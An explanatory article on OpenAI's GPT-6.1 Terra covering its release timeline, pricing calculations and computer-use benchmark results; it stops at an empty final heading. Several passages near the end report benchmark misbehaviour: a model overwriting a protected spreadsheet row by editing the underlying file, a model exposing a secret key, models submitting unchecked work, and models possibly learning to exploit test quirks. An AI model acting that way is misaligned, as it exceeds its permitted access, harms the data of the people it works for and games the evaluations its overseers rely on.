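# GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's mid-tier model of October 2026

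## What is GPT-6.1 Terra?

GPT-6.1 Terra is an AI model that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. It takes in text and images and produces text. OpenAI designed it for routine office work on a computer, such as reading what is on a screen, clicking through applications, filling in forms and drafting messages. It also writes code. It replaces GPT-5.6 Terra at half the price. In OpenAI's range, it is below the more capable Astra and Sol models and above the cheaper Luna.

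A typical job for GPT-6.1 Terra is reading incoming invoices and entering their details into accounting software, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. The post's other examples include interpreting technical drawings and editing videos. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, calls the model a kind of compromise, faster and cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol and meant for tasks that don't need the stronger model. A single invoice is not hard to read, but when a company has a hundred thousand of them, speed and price matter about as much as peak ability.

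### Tokens, effort, benchmarks and harnesses

Models of this kind read and write in tokens, which are units of text or image data. A text token is often a piece of a word and, as a rule of thumb, averages about three-quarters of an English word. Developers connect their programs to the model through OpenAI's API, which passes text and images to the model and returns its output, and they pay for every token sent or returned. ChatGPT users instead pay for a subscription that includes a usage allowance.

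Before it answers, the model can work through a problem in writing, which also uses tokens. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much it does this. At "none", it answers immediately. At "max", a level OpenAI introduced with the GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it may write at length first, which takes longer and costs more. The same model at two effort settings can therefore differ in quality, speed and cost almost as much as two different models.

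Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In Terminal-Bench, for example, a model must carry out jobs by typing commands into a computer's command line. Benchmark scores can mislead because the tasks, or similar ones, may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI raised this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the new tasks may also have been harder.

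A model on its own only returns text. A program called the harness gives it tools, passes on its actions and returns the results. When a model operates ordinary software, which OpenAI calls computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an instruction, such as a click at a certain point. The harness carries out the instruction and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task is finished or abandoned. A model that carries out a task over many such steps is called an agent.

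Harnesses affect results, and their effect can be hard to separate from the model's. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding tool. It said the two changes together made tasks finish 1.9 times as fast on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, but that figure does not show how much of the gain came from the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments, OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness with two settings changed, which it said was meant to match real use better.

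Effort settings make scores even harder to compare. The scores from Astra's launch are the best that each model reached at any effort level, whereas OpenAI gives some of Terra's results at medium effort and others at max. Interpreting a score requires knowing both the effort setting and the harness. OpenAI also runs its tests in a research environment or through the API, and warns that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

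### The four tiers and the order of release

OpenAI introduced the name Terra on 26 June 2026, when it previewed three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced model for everyday work, and Luna as the fast and cheap one. According to the same post, the number marks the generation, and the name marks a lasting level of capability that can advance at its own pace. OpenAI had previously given its smaller models labels such as "mini", and the file-storage company Box puts Terra at roughly that level in its *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra model card*.

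At the US government's request, OpenAI first previewed the GPT-5.6 models only with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. General release followed on 9 July, the date that *GPT 5.6 Terra*, from the hosting company Vercel, lists for the cheapest model in the series.

On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as a new top tier, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Terra had been the middle of three tiers and became the third of four, so "mid-tier" now slightly overstates its rank.

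GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna followed. Both existed by 7 October, when OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update to the pair. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了* by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, and GPT-6.1 Terra came out 27 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Kind of release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Limited preview |
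| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | General release |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | First model of the Astra tier, at first for selected organisations |
| Between 3 September and 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | New generation of both tiers |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Update |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | First new Terra since July |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Update |

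The Terra tier went straight from 5.6 to 6.1, with no GPT-6 Terra, so any comparison between the old Terra and the new one spans a change of generation. The Astra tier also skipped a number, going from 6 to 6.2. The November release did not include a new Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of the models in that release, covers only Astra and Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra was therefore still the newest Terra at that point, one version behind the two tiers above it.

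### Specification

The context window, the amount of material the model can process at once, is 1,050,000 tokens, or about 790,000 English words. Input and output share this window, and a single response can be up to 128,000 tokens long. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for Astra, which has the same context window and output limit. That leaves 128,000 tokens for the output.

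OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same context window and output limit for all three GPT-5.6 models and for GPT-5.5. The knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, is later than before. For GPT-5.6 Terra it was 16 February 2026, according to the AI platform Oxen.ai in *GPT 5.6 Terra*. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), a directory entry drawn from OpenAI's changelog and model page, gives the new model's cutoff as 1 June 2026, almost five months before its release. Information about later events has to come from the user or a search tool.

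| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window (tokens) | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Longest output (tokens) | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Knowledge cutoff | 16 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | None to max | None to max | Low to max |

Terra has six effort settings: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. Astra has the same settings except "none", which suits Terra's work better because someone sorting thousands of product photos may want answers without any deliberation.

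The model returns only text, but it can use tools to do other kinds of work. Wheatley's list of tasks includes creating images, which Terra can do by calling a separate image generator offered by OpenAI, and editing videos, which it can do by operating editing software as a person would. OpenAI also offers web search, file search and a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. Developers can define their own functions for the model to call and make it return answers in a fixed format that another program can process. They cannot fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

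### Who can use it, and where

Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans got access on the day of release through ChatGPT Work and Codex. ChatGPT Work is the agent feature inside ChatGPT, where the model carries out tasks that users describe, working in a browser or in other companies' applications. Codex is the coding tool, where the model writes and changes software. Wheatley does not list the free plan or the Business plan among those with access. The absence of Business is a little surprising because OpenAI had named that plan for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Wheatley's report may simply have left it out.

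Subscribers do not pay by the token, but they benefit from the lower price because their usage allowance covers more tasks with the new Terra than with the old one. OpenAI says it also covers "substantially more" than with GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

The model's API name is gpt-6.1-terra. OpenAI offers it through the Responses and Chat Completions APIs. According to TrustList, tool calling works only through Responses, which matters for anyone building an agent.

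It is less clear whether businesses can also get Terra from the large cloud companies. On the morning after the release, MapleHill Labs (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed*, listed only OpenAI's own service, at its standard, slower and faster levels. It did not list Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, although both had carried GPT-5.6 models and OpenAI named both when it announced Astra. OpenAI's developer documentation, in the menu beside its *Changelog*, also has guides for using its models through Bedrock and Google Cloud. This precedent suggests that the cloud companies will eventually offer Terra, but it does not confirm that they already do.

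Other companies quickly added GPT-6.1 Terra to their products. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 테라, 깃허브 코파일럿 정식 탑재…반값인데 터미널벤치는 2배 뛰었다* that it was generally available in GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, by 27 October. GitHub presents it as a model for everyday agent coding and command-line work that costs less than GPT-6.1 Sol. The web-hosting company Netlify also added it, and its customers can call the model without their own OpenAI key, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners*.

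MapleHill Labs also lists a "GPT-6.1 Terra Pro" at the same price per token. This is probably a mode of the same model rather than a fifth tier, since Oxen.ai describes a pro reasoning mode in GPT-5.6 Terra for tasks where quality comes first.

### Training, size and architecture

Far less is public about how OpenAI made Terra. The specification that MapleHill Labs compiled does not list the model's architecture or number of parameters. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, and their number is the usual measure of its size. The specification lists the licence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot download the model and count its parameters themselves.

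OpenAI did disclose some details of Astra's training. Axios reported that it was the company's largest training run to date, used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) at its Stargate site in Texas, and was the first in which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Some of this may also apply to Terra. OpenAI published Terra's safety results as an extension of the larger model's system card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but a shared safety document is weak evidence of shared training. The training differed in at least one way, since Terra's data runs a month past Astra's. OpenAI may have trained Terra separately, or derived it from a larger model and added newer material, and the cutoff dates are consistent with either.

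## How much cheaper is it?

GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. OpenAI describes its standard prices as 50% lower than those of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They are exactly half of Sol's. Compared with GPT-5.6 Terra, the smallest saving on any type of token is 50%, and most tasks cost less than half as much.

### Prices by type of token

OpenAI can bill for four kinds of token. Input tokens are what the developer's program sends, and output tokens are what the model writes, including any working before the answer. The other two kinds come from caching. The model retains nothing from earlier requests, so a program that processes invoices has to send the same instructions with every invoice. OpenAI can store the processed form of this repeated text for a while. It charges a little more than the input price to store the text (a cache write) and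 far less than the input price each time the program sends it again (cached input).

| US dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Cache write (30 minutes) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $12.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
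| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 |

The GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 rates come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, as of early November. The GPT-5.6 Terra rates come from the same list as of August.

GPT-6.1 Terra costs 50% less than the old Terra for input and cache writes, about 58% less for output and 75% less for cached input. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) also points out that the cuts differ by token type. Output now costs five times as much as input, down from six times, and cached input costs a twentieth of the input price, down from a tenth. OpenAI introduced the larger cached-input discount with GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to its changelog. GPT-6 Sol, released a week earlier at the same input and output prices, still had the smaller discount.

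A task that uses the same tokens on both models therefore costs between a quarter and a half as much on the new Terra. OpenAI reports about one-third the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, which is within that range. OpenAI also says Terra's price per token is one-tenth of GPT-6 Astra's, which is correct except for cached input, where it is one-twentieth.

### Two reductions in four months

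OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Terra in June at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, as the developer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. Cached input cost $0.25 per million tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI cut all three rates by 20% on 30 July.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
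| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra, at announcement | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, after the cut | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |

In July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributed the price cuts to efficiency improvements in the models, the software that runs them and the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of that software, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Efficiency can't fully explain the new prices, though, because OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on the same day and left Sol's unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

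GPT-6 Sol came out on September 22 at $2 for input and $10 for output, so for about five weeks a model from the tier above cost less than GPT-5.6 Terra. Switching to GPT-6.1 Terra saves a developer exactly half if they were using GPT-6.1 Sol, and more if they were still using GPT-5.6 Terra.

Developers have to switch models to get the October price. OpenAI did not cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra again, and in late November still listed it at $2 and $12 on its rate card for large organisations that pay by the token.

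### What an invoice costs

The same rate card gives the formula for the cost of a task. Each kind of token is multiplied by its own price, and the results are added up:

Cost per task = (fresh input × input price + cached input × cached-input price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Fresh input is input that does not come from the cache. Where OpenAI charges for cache writes, they add a fourth term.

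Suppose processing an invoice takes 5,000 tokens of fresh input for the scanned page and a screenshot or two, 15,000 tokens of cached instructions, and 1,000 tokens of output. Ignoring cache writes, this costs $0.025 on GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.01075 on GPT-6.1 Terra, which is 57% less.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 fresh input tokens | $0.01000 | $0.00500 | $0.01000 |
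| 15,000 cached input tokens | $0.00300 | $0.00075 | $0.00150 |
| 1,000 output tokens | $0.01200 | $0.00500 | $0.01000 |
| One invoice | $0.02500 | $0.01075 | $0.02150 |
| 100,000 invoices | $2,500 | $1,075 | $2,150 |

Cached text makes up most of the tokens here but only 7% of the new Terra's bill. The 1,000 output tokens account for almost half of the bill, so reasoning effort strongly affects the cost. A higher setting usually adds output tokens but doesn't change the price of each one. The next table varies only the output.

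| Output tokens per invoice | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | $0.01540 | $0.00675 |
| 1,000 | $0.02500 | $0.01075 |
| 4,000 | $0.06100 | $0.02575 |
| 10,000 | $0.13300 | $0.05575 |

Terra costs less than half as much as the old model for output of the same length. But it costs more if it writes over 3,850 tokens where the old model wrote 1,000. Against GPT-6.1 Sol writing 1,000 tokens, the break-even point is 3,150, so Terra at high effort could cost more than Sol at low effort. Comparing prices per token isn't enough to tell which model is cheaper for a particular job, so a developer has to run the job on both and count the tokens.

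### Long tasks, mistakes and idle caches

Computer use has a different mix of tokens from a single invoice. Each new screenshot usually goes to the model along with everything that came before, so the cached part keeps growing. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each step starts with the same 15,000 tokens of cached instructions, adds a 2,000-token screenshot and gets 150 tokens back. The harness sends 40,000 fresh tokens and 680,000 cached ones in total, leaving out the model's own short replies, which are also sent back as input. The task costs $0.252 on GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.089 on GPT-6.1 Terra, a saving of 65%. Without the deeper cache discount, it would cost $0.123 on the new model. The 75% cut in the price of cached input therefore matters a good deal for the kind of work that OpenAI built Terra to do.

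Mistakes can cost more than tokens. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors. OpenAI benefits from this argument because it also sells expensive models, but the arithmetic supports her. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour needs one minute to correct a wrong entry, each correction costs $0.50. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $0.01075 more per invoice than GPT-6.1 Terra, so it would make up the difference by preventing just over two corrections per hundred invoices. Astra, at $0.115 per invoice, would have to prevent about 21 per hundred.

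The invoice example leaves out cache writes, which add little to the cost per invoice for a company that processes invoices all day. Storing the 15,000 tokens of instructions for 30 minutes costs $0.01875, which can be spread over hundreds of invoices. But if one invoice arrives every hour and the cache has lapsed each time, every invoice needs a new write and its cost rises to $0.02875, compared with $0.025 without caching.

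Since 20 October, developers have also been able to keep text in the cache for 12 hours, at 2.5 times the input price instead of 1.25 times. With one invoice an hour for 12 hours, this lowers the average cost per invoice to about $0.014. The longer storage saves money once the program has reused the text twice.

### Slower, faster and longer requests

*GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* lists two OpenAI services at half the standard price for developers who can wait. Batch takes a set of requests and returns the answers later, and flex handles single requests at lower priority. Fast mode costs twice the standard price. OpenAI sells an "ultrafast" mode for Astra and Sol at several times the standard price, but not for Terra.

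In late November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* still listed GPT-6.1 Terra under Flex, with a note that OpenAI was winding down the service and would add no new models to it. It also listed a smaller discount for background requests, but with a time limit. The discount was 30% for completion within two hours and 40% for completion within eight.

| Service | Input | Cached input | Output | 100,000 invoices |
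| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2,150 |
| Standard | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $1,075 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $0.70 | $0.035 | $3.50 | $752.50 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $0.60 | $0.03 | $3.00 | $645 |
| Batch or flex | $0.50 | $0.025 | $2.50 | $537.50 |

According to OpenAI, the old Terra on flex cost $1 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $6 for output. The new Terra's standard service costs no more than that for any kind of token, so developers who used to accept delays to save money can now get answers without the delay for the same price or less. Fast mode on the new Terra costs no more than standard service did on the old one.

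When a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and multiplies the output rate by 1.5, according to TrustList. The higher rates apply to the whole request, not only the tokens above the limit, so a request with 272,000 fresh input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.282, while one with 1,000 more input tokens costs $0.561. The old Terra had the same multipliers, so the new model's percentage saving is the same for long prompts. In the computer-use example above, an agent would cross the limit after about 128 screenshots unless the harness trimmed the history. The context window holds 1,050,000 tokens, so most of it is available only at the higher rates.

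Some charges do not depend on the model. OpenAI adds 10% for processing in a particular region. Each web search costs $0.01, plus the tokens it brings in. One search per invoice would have added 40% to the $0.025 cost on GPT-5.6 Terra, but it adds 93% on GPT-6.1 Terra. Fixed fees like this take up more of the bill as tokens get cheaper, so the bill of a developer who needs many searches will fall by a much smaller percentage than token prices did.

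### Usage allowances in ChatGPT Work and Codex

OpenAI did not change any plan's overall usage limits, according to the 26 October entry in *Versjonsmerknader*, the Norwegian edition of its release notes. An allowance covers more tasks with the new Terra because each task uses less of it. The July cut also reduced the credits Terra consumed while leaving subscription prices and quotas the same. The release notes list Business among the plans with access, although EconoTimes left it out.

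It is harder to work out how much further a subscription plan goes. If allowances followed API prices exactly, a plan that covered 100 of the example invoices on GPT-5.6 Terra would cover about 233 on GPT-6.1 Terra, 116 on GPT-6.1 Sol and 22 on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI promises "substantially more" tasks than with Sol but only "more" than with the old Terra, which doesn't quite fit these figures, where the gain over the old Terra is larger. Sol may use more tokens per task, or OpenAI may count subscribers' usage differently from API usage.

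OpenAI also changed a default, so some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work may now get Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at its "light" setting. Whether their allowance lasts longer depends on how much more Terra writes at the higher effort.

Large organisations that pay by the token in ChatGPT Work and Codex are charged the same standard rates as API customers: $1, $0.05 and $5. Codex is slightly cheaper in practice because OpenAI does not charge for cache writes there and waives the long-prompt surcharge for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. Customers who use Codex with their own API key pay API prices, including the surcharge.

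Two days after the release, OpenAI began offering eligible Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in free API credits. At standard rates, $500 would pay for about 46,500 of the example invoices on GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 20,000 on the model it replaced.

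## How well does it read a screen and operate software?

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra operates software better than GPT-5.6 Terra did, and that it reasons better about images, where it comes close to the company's larger models. Apart from Agents' Last Exam, the evidence comes from two benchmarks, OSWorld 2.1 and MMMU-Pro. Both comparisons are OpenAI's own, and they show more about how Terra ranks against other models than about how often it finishes a job. Other models' results on the previous version of OSWorld suggest that long office tasks still go wrong more than half the time.

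### The computer-use loop

In computer use, the model works from one screenshot to the next. To fill in the amount on an invoice form, for example, it finds the "Amount" field in the screenshot and might return a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top. If the next screenshot shows the cursor in the right field, the model returns the keystrokes for the amount. Scrolling, dragging and keyboard shortcuts work the same way.

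The model sees only still images, and the screen can change between an image and the next action. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a hotel-booking task in which a pop-up keeps moving across the page. The model finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the model clicks. A faster model should have less trouble with this. OpenAI says Terra carries out tasks more than three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, as reported in *OpenAI 低成本新模型 GPT-6.1 Terra 发布* (杨, 2026).

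Some harnesses let the model return several actions at once, for example to click a field, type an amount and press Tab. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, this cut Claude Opus 4.8's average number of turns per task from 191 to 103, and the share of tasks it completed rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.6%. But the model doesn't see the screen between those actions, so if the click misses, the text goes to the wrong place.

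The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests only whether a model can find the right element on a screen. The model gets a screenshot of professional software and a description of one element, and has to point to it. In September, before Terra came out, OpenAI published scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are too far apart for either to be much of a guide to Terra's.

### How small errors add up

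If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates and task lengths. The task length in the last column is the average number of steps that Claude Opus 4.7 took on OSWorld 2.0 when it returned one action at a time.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
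| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

If an invoice takes 20 steps, a model with 99% success per step would get about 18,000 out of 100,000 invoices wrong. At 99.9%, it would get about 2,000 wrong.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, but a click that misses its field is often obvious in the next screenshot. A model that caught and fixed four out of five errors would raise its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 82%. Astra's ScreenSpot-Pro score also shows that the calculation can be too pessimistic. At 92.7% per click, Astra would have only a 47% chance of hitting ten targets in a row, yet it makes good progress on tasks with far more steps. Most buttons are probably easier to find than the benchmark's targets, and a model can usually try again.

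Errors also tend to cluster. A model that misreads a date format may enter the date wrongly on every invoice from one supplier and make no mistakes on the rest. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more invoices fully correct than scattered errors would, but they can ruin a whole batch.

Returning one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks and took about 190 steps per task. Working backward under the same assumptions, that implies a success rate of about 99.1% per step. This is only a rough equivalent, because *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the main problems were forgetting requirements, overlooking messages that arrived during the task, guessing instead of asking the user, and submitting unchecked work, rather than missing clicks. Models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

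Clicking can still be a problem, at least on shorter tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to find where models go wrong. Click mistakes and actions unrelated to the current subgoal were among the main types of failure. Claude Opus 5, one of the best performers, scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

Models fail more often on longer tasks, as the calculation predicts. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But 44% of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour were still hard for the models, often because they depended on timing or on checking something visually.

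### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.1

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in 2024 with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. At the time, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. In July 2025, XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which addressed more than 300 issues. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.5% on it.

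The research group Epoch AI found that OSWorld scores were hard to interpret. About 15% of the tasks needed only a command line, and in another 30% a model could replace much of the clicking with scripts. About 10% had errors serious enough to make them invalid.

OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, has fewer tasks, but they are much longer.

| | OSWorld 1.0 | OSWorld 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 369 | 108 |
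| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Average steps for a model | About 30 | More than 250 |
| Apps and services per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, and partial credit |

One new task is to submit an expense claim. The model has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the model can resolve only by asking the user, played by another AI model.

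Tasks average 27 checkpoints each. The scoring program checks the final state of the computer, so the order of the work doesn't matter. Most checkpoints are automatic tests of files and records. An AI judge decides the rest, which make up about 12% of the total score. According to Epoch AI, the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that a model passes, and the binary score is the share of tasks in which it passes all of them.

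The two scores can be very different. If an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the model passes 26, it gets a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero. The partial score may be fair if the model missed a file name, but it is of little use if the model missed the account number for the payment. Claude Opus 4.8's best partial score was 54.8%, but it completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The highest result listed in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, a data company and benchmark partner, is for Claude Opus 5, with a partial score of 77.67% and a binary score of 44.33%.

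OpenAI tested Terra on OSWorld 2.1. Judging by the version number, 2.1 is probably a modest revision of 2.0, with broadly similar tasks and scoring, but scores from the two versions may not be comparable. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, says that even the June and August releases of 2.0 differ in their tasks and grading. Some companies also report scores on a smaller set of tasks that work without internet access. Snorkel AI lists a second result for Claude Opus 5, also at max effort, with a partial score of 68.31%, more than nine points below the first.

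### Terra's results on OSWorld

According to 杨's account of OpenAI's results, GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort beat GPT-5.6 Terra's best score on OSWorld 2.1, at a clearly lower cost per task. The account doesn't include the scores or the costs.

The comparison puts the new model at a disadvantage because it uses the new model's result at a middle effort setting and the old model's best result. Effort can change scores substantially. Snorkel AI lists two partial scores for Claude Opus 5 at each effort level, and from medium to max the lower one rises by about 8 points and the higher one by about 13. If effort matters as much for Terra, the new model is probably well ahead of the old one at the same setting.

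The lower cost is less surprising, because GPT-6.1 Terra's tokens cost between a quarter and a half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra's, and medium effort normally uses fewer of them than max. Long tasks benefit most because cached history makes up more of their input. If the 20-step example from the discussion of prices took 100 steps, with the same instructions, screenshots and replies, it would cost about $0.85 on GPT-6.1 Terra and $2.86 on GPT-5.6 Terra. The 100-step version would cost about nine and a half times as much as the 20-step version on the new model.

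Most of that money pays for input. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 and wrote 37,100 tokens per task. Even at GPT-6 Astra's output price, those tokens would have cost less than $2, so cheaper cached input may save more on such tasks than any cut in output.

GPT-5.6 Terra's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 50.2% at max effort, according to the *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) from Yutori, which makes its own computer-use agent. That score is a rough baseline for GPT-6.1 Terra.

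| Model | Partial score on OSWorld 2.0 | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | Full set, xhigh effort |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.2% | 500-step limit, max effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | Full set, max effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Offline subset, best at any effort |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Offline subset, max effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Offline subset, best at any effort |

OpenAI reported the Astra score and the higher GPT-5.6 Sol score. It also estimated from simulations that Astra would take about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Steel.dev calculated the GPT-6.1 Sol figure from OpenAI's statement that the model was 2.1 points behind Astra.

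If OSWorld 2.1 is about as hard as 2.0, Terra's partial score at medium effort is above 50%. Models at that level don't finish many tasks. GPT-5.5, with a partial score of 49.5%, completed 13% of them. Terra may do much better, but the claim that it beat its predecessor would be true even if it completed only one in five tasks.

Entering an invoice is a much shorter task than most of these, so OSWorld 2.1 probably understates how often Terra would get one right. Invoice entry is closer to the tasks in the original OSWorld, where Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5%. At that success rate, a company with 100,000 invoices would still have to correct 16,500 of them. High-volume work requires reliability that neither version was built to measure, since a test with 108 or 369 tasks can't distinguish well between one error in a thousand and one in five hundred.

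### Reasoning about images

MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU benchmark, tests whether a model can answer university-level questions about images such as charts, diagrams and medical scans. It leaves out MMMU questions that models could answer without seeing the image, and raises the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, so guessing is less likely to succeed. In one part of the test, the question appears inside the image, so the model has to read it there, much as it would read a screen.

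According to 杨, GPT-6.1 Terra beat GPT-5.6 Terra at every effort setting and came close to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Covering every setting makes this comparison more straightforward than the one on OSWorld. It also suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on letting the model work for longer, which matters to a company that wants to sort thousands of scanned documents cheaply. It is less clear how close Terra is to the larger models. If all three score near the top of the scale, a small difference between them may be a poor guide to how they would handle harder images.

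A good MMMU-Pro score is also weak evidence that a model can operate software. The model answers one question about static images, without having to click anything or remember what it did 50 steps earlier. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, models that were better with images were not always better at handling a task. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that required visual precision, with a partial score of 51.2% against 43.9%. Opus did better on tasks where the model had to know when to ask the user, by 52.0% to 43.1%, although there were only six of those. MMMU-Pro may be the more relevant test for work such as interpreting technical drawings, while OSWorld is more relevant for filling in forms.

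### What the tests leave out

OSWorld 2.0 uses copies of websites hosted by its creators, so the layouts stay the same for every model and no site blocks a model as a bot. On the live web, Terra would face changing layouts and bot blocking. The creators also say that some occupations are underrepresented, that scores may depend on the mix of tasks and vary between runs, and that models may learn to exploit quirks of the test environment over time.

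The tests in *OSWORLD 2.0* reveal little about logins or irreversible actions, though the paper doesn't list either among its limitations. The hotel-booking task ends before the user would enter any personal information. Other tasks end with the model submitting something, such as an expense claim or a visa application, to a copy of the real service. The testers can reset everything afterwards, but a company can't do that after paying the wrong supplier.

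A good score also doesn't prove that a model uses a mouse well. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. This can be a sensible shortcut, but in a purchasing task GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. If Terra works similarly, its score may overstate how well it would operate old accounting software that can only be used through on-screen forms.

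Harmful side effects don't necessarily lower the score either. OSWorld 2.0 checks for them in some tasks, but Snorkel AI says these safety reports are separate from the score for completing the task. In one case, a model could upload a software project as instructed but also expose a secret key left in one of the files.

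## How does it do on Agents' Last Exam?

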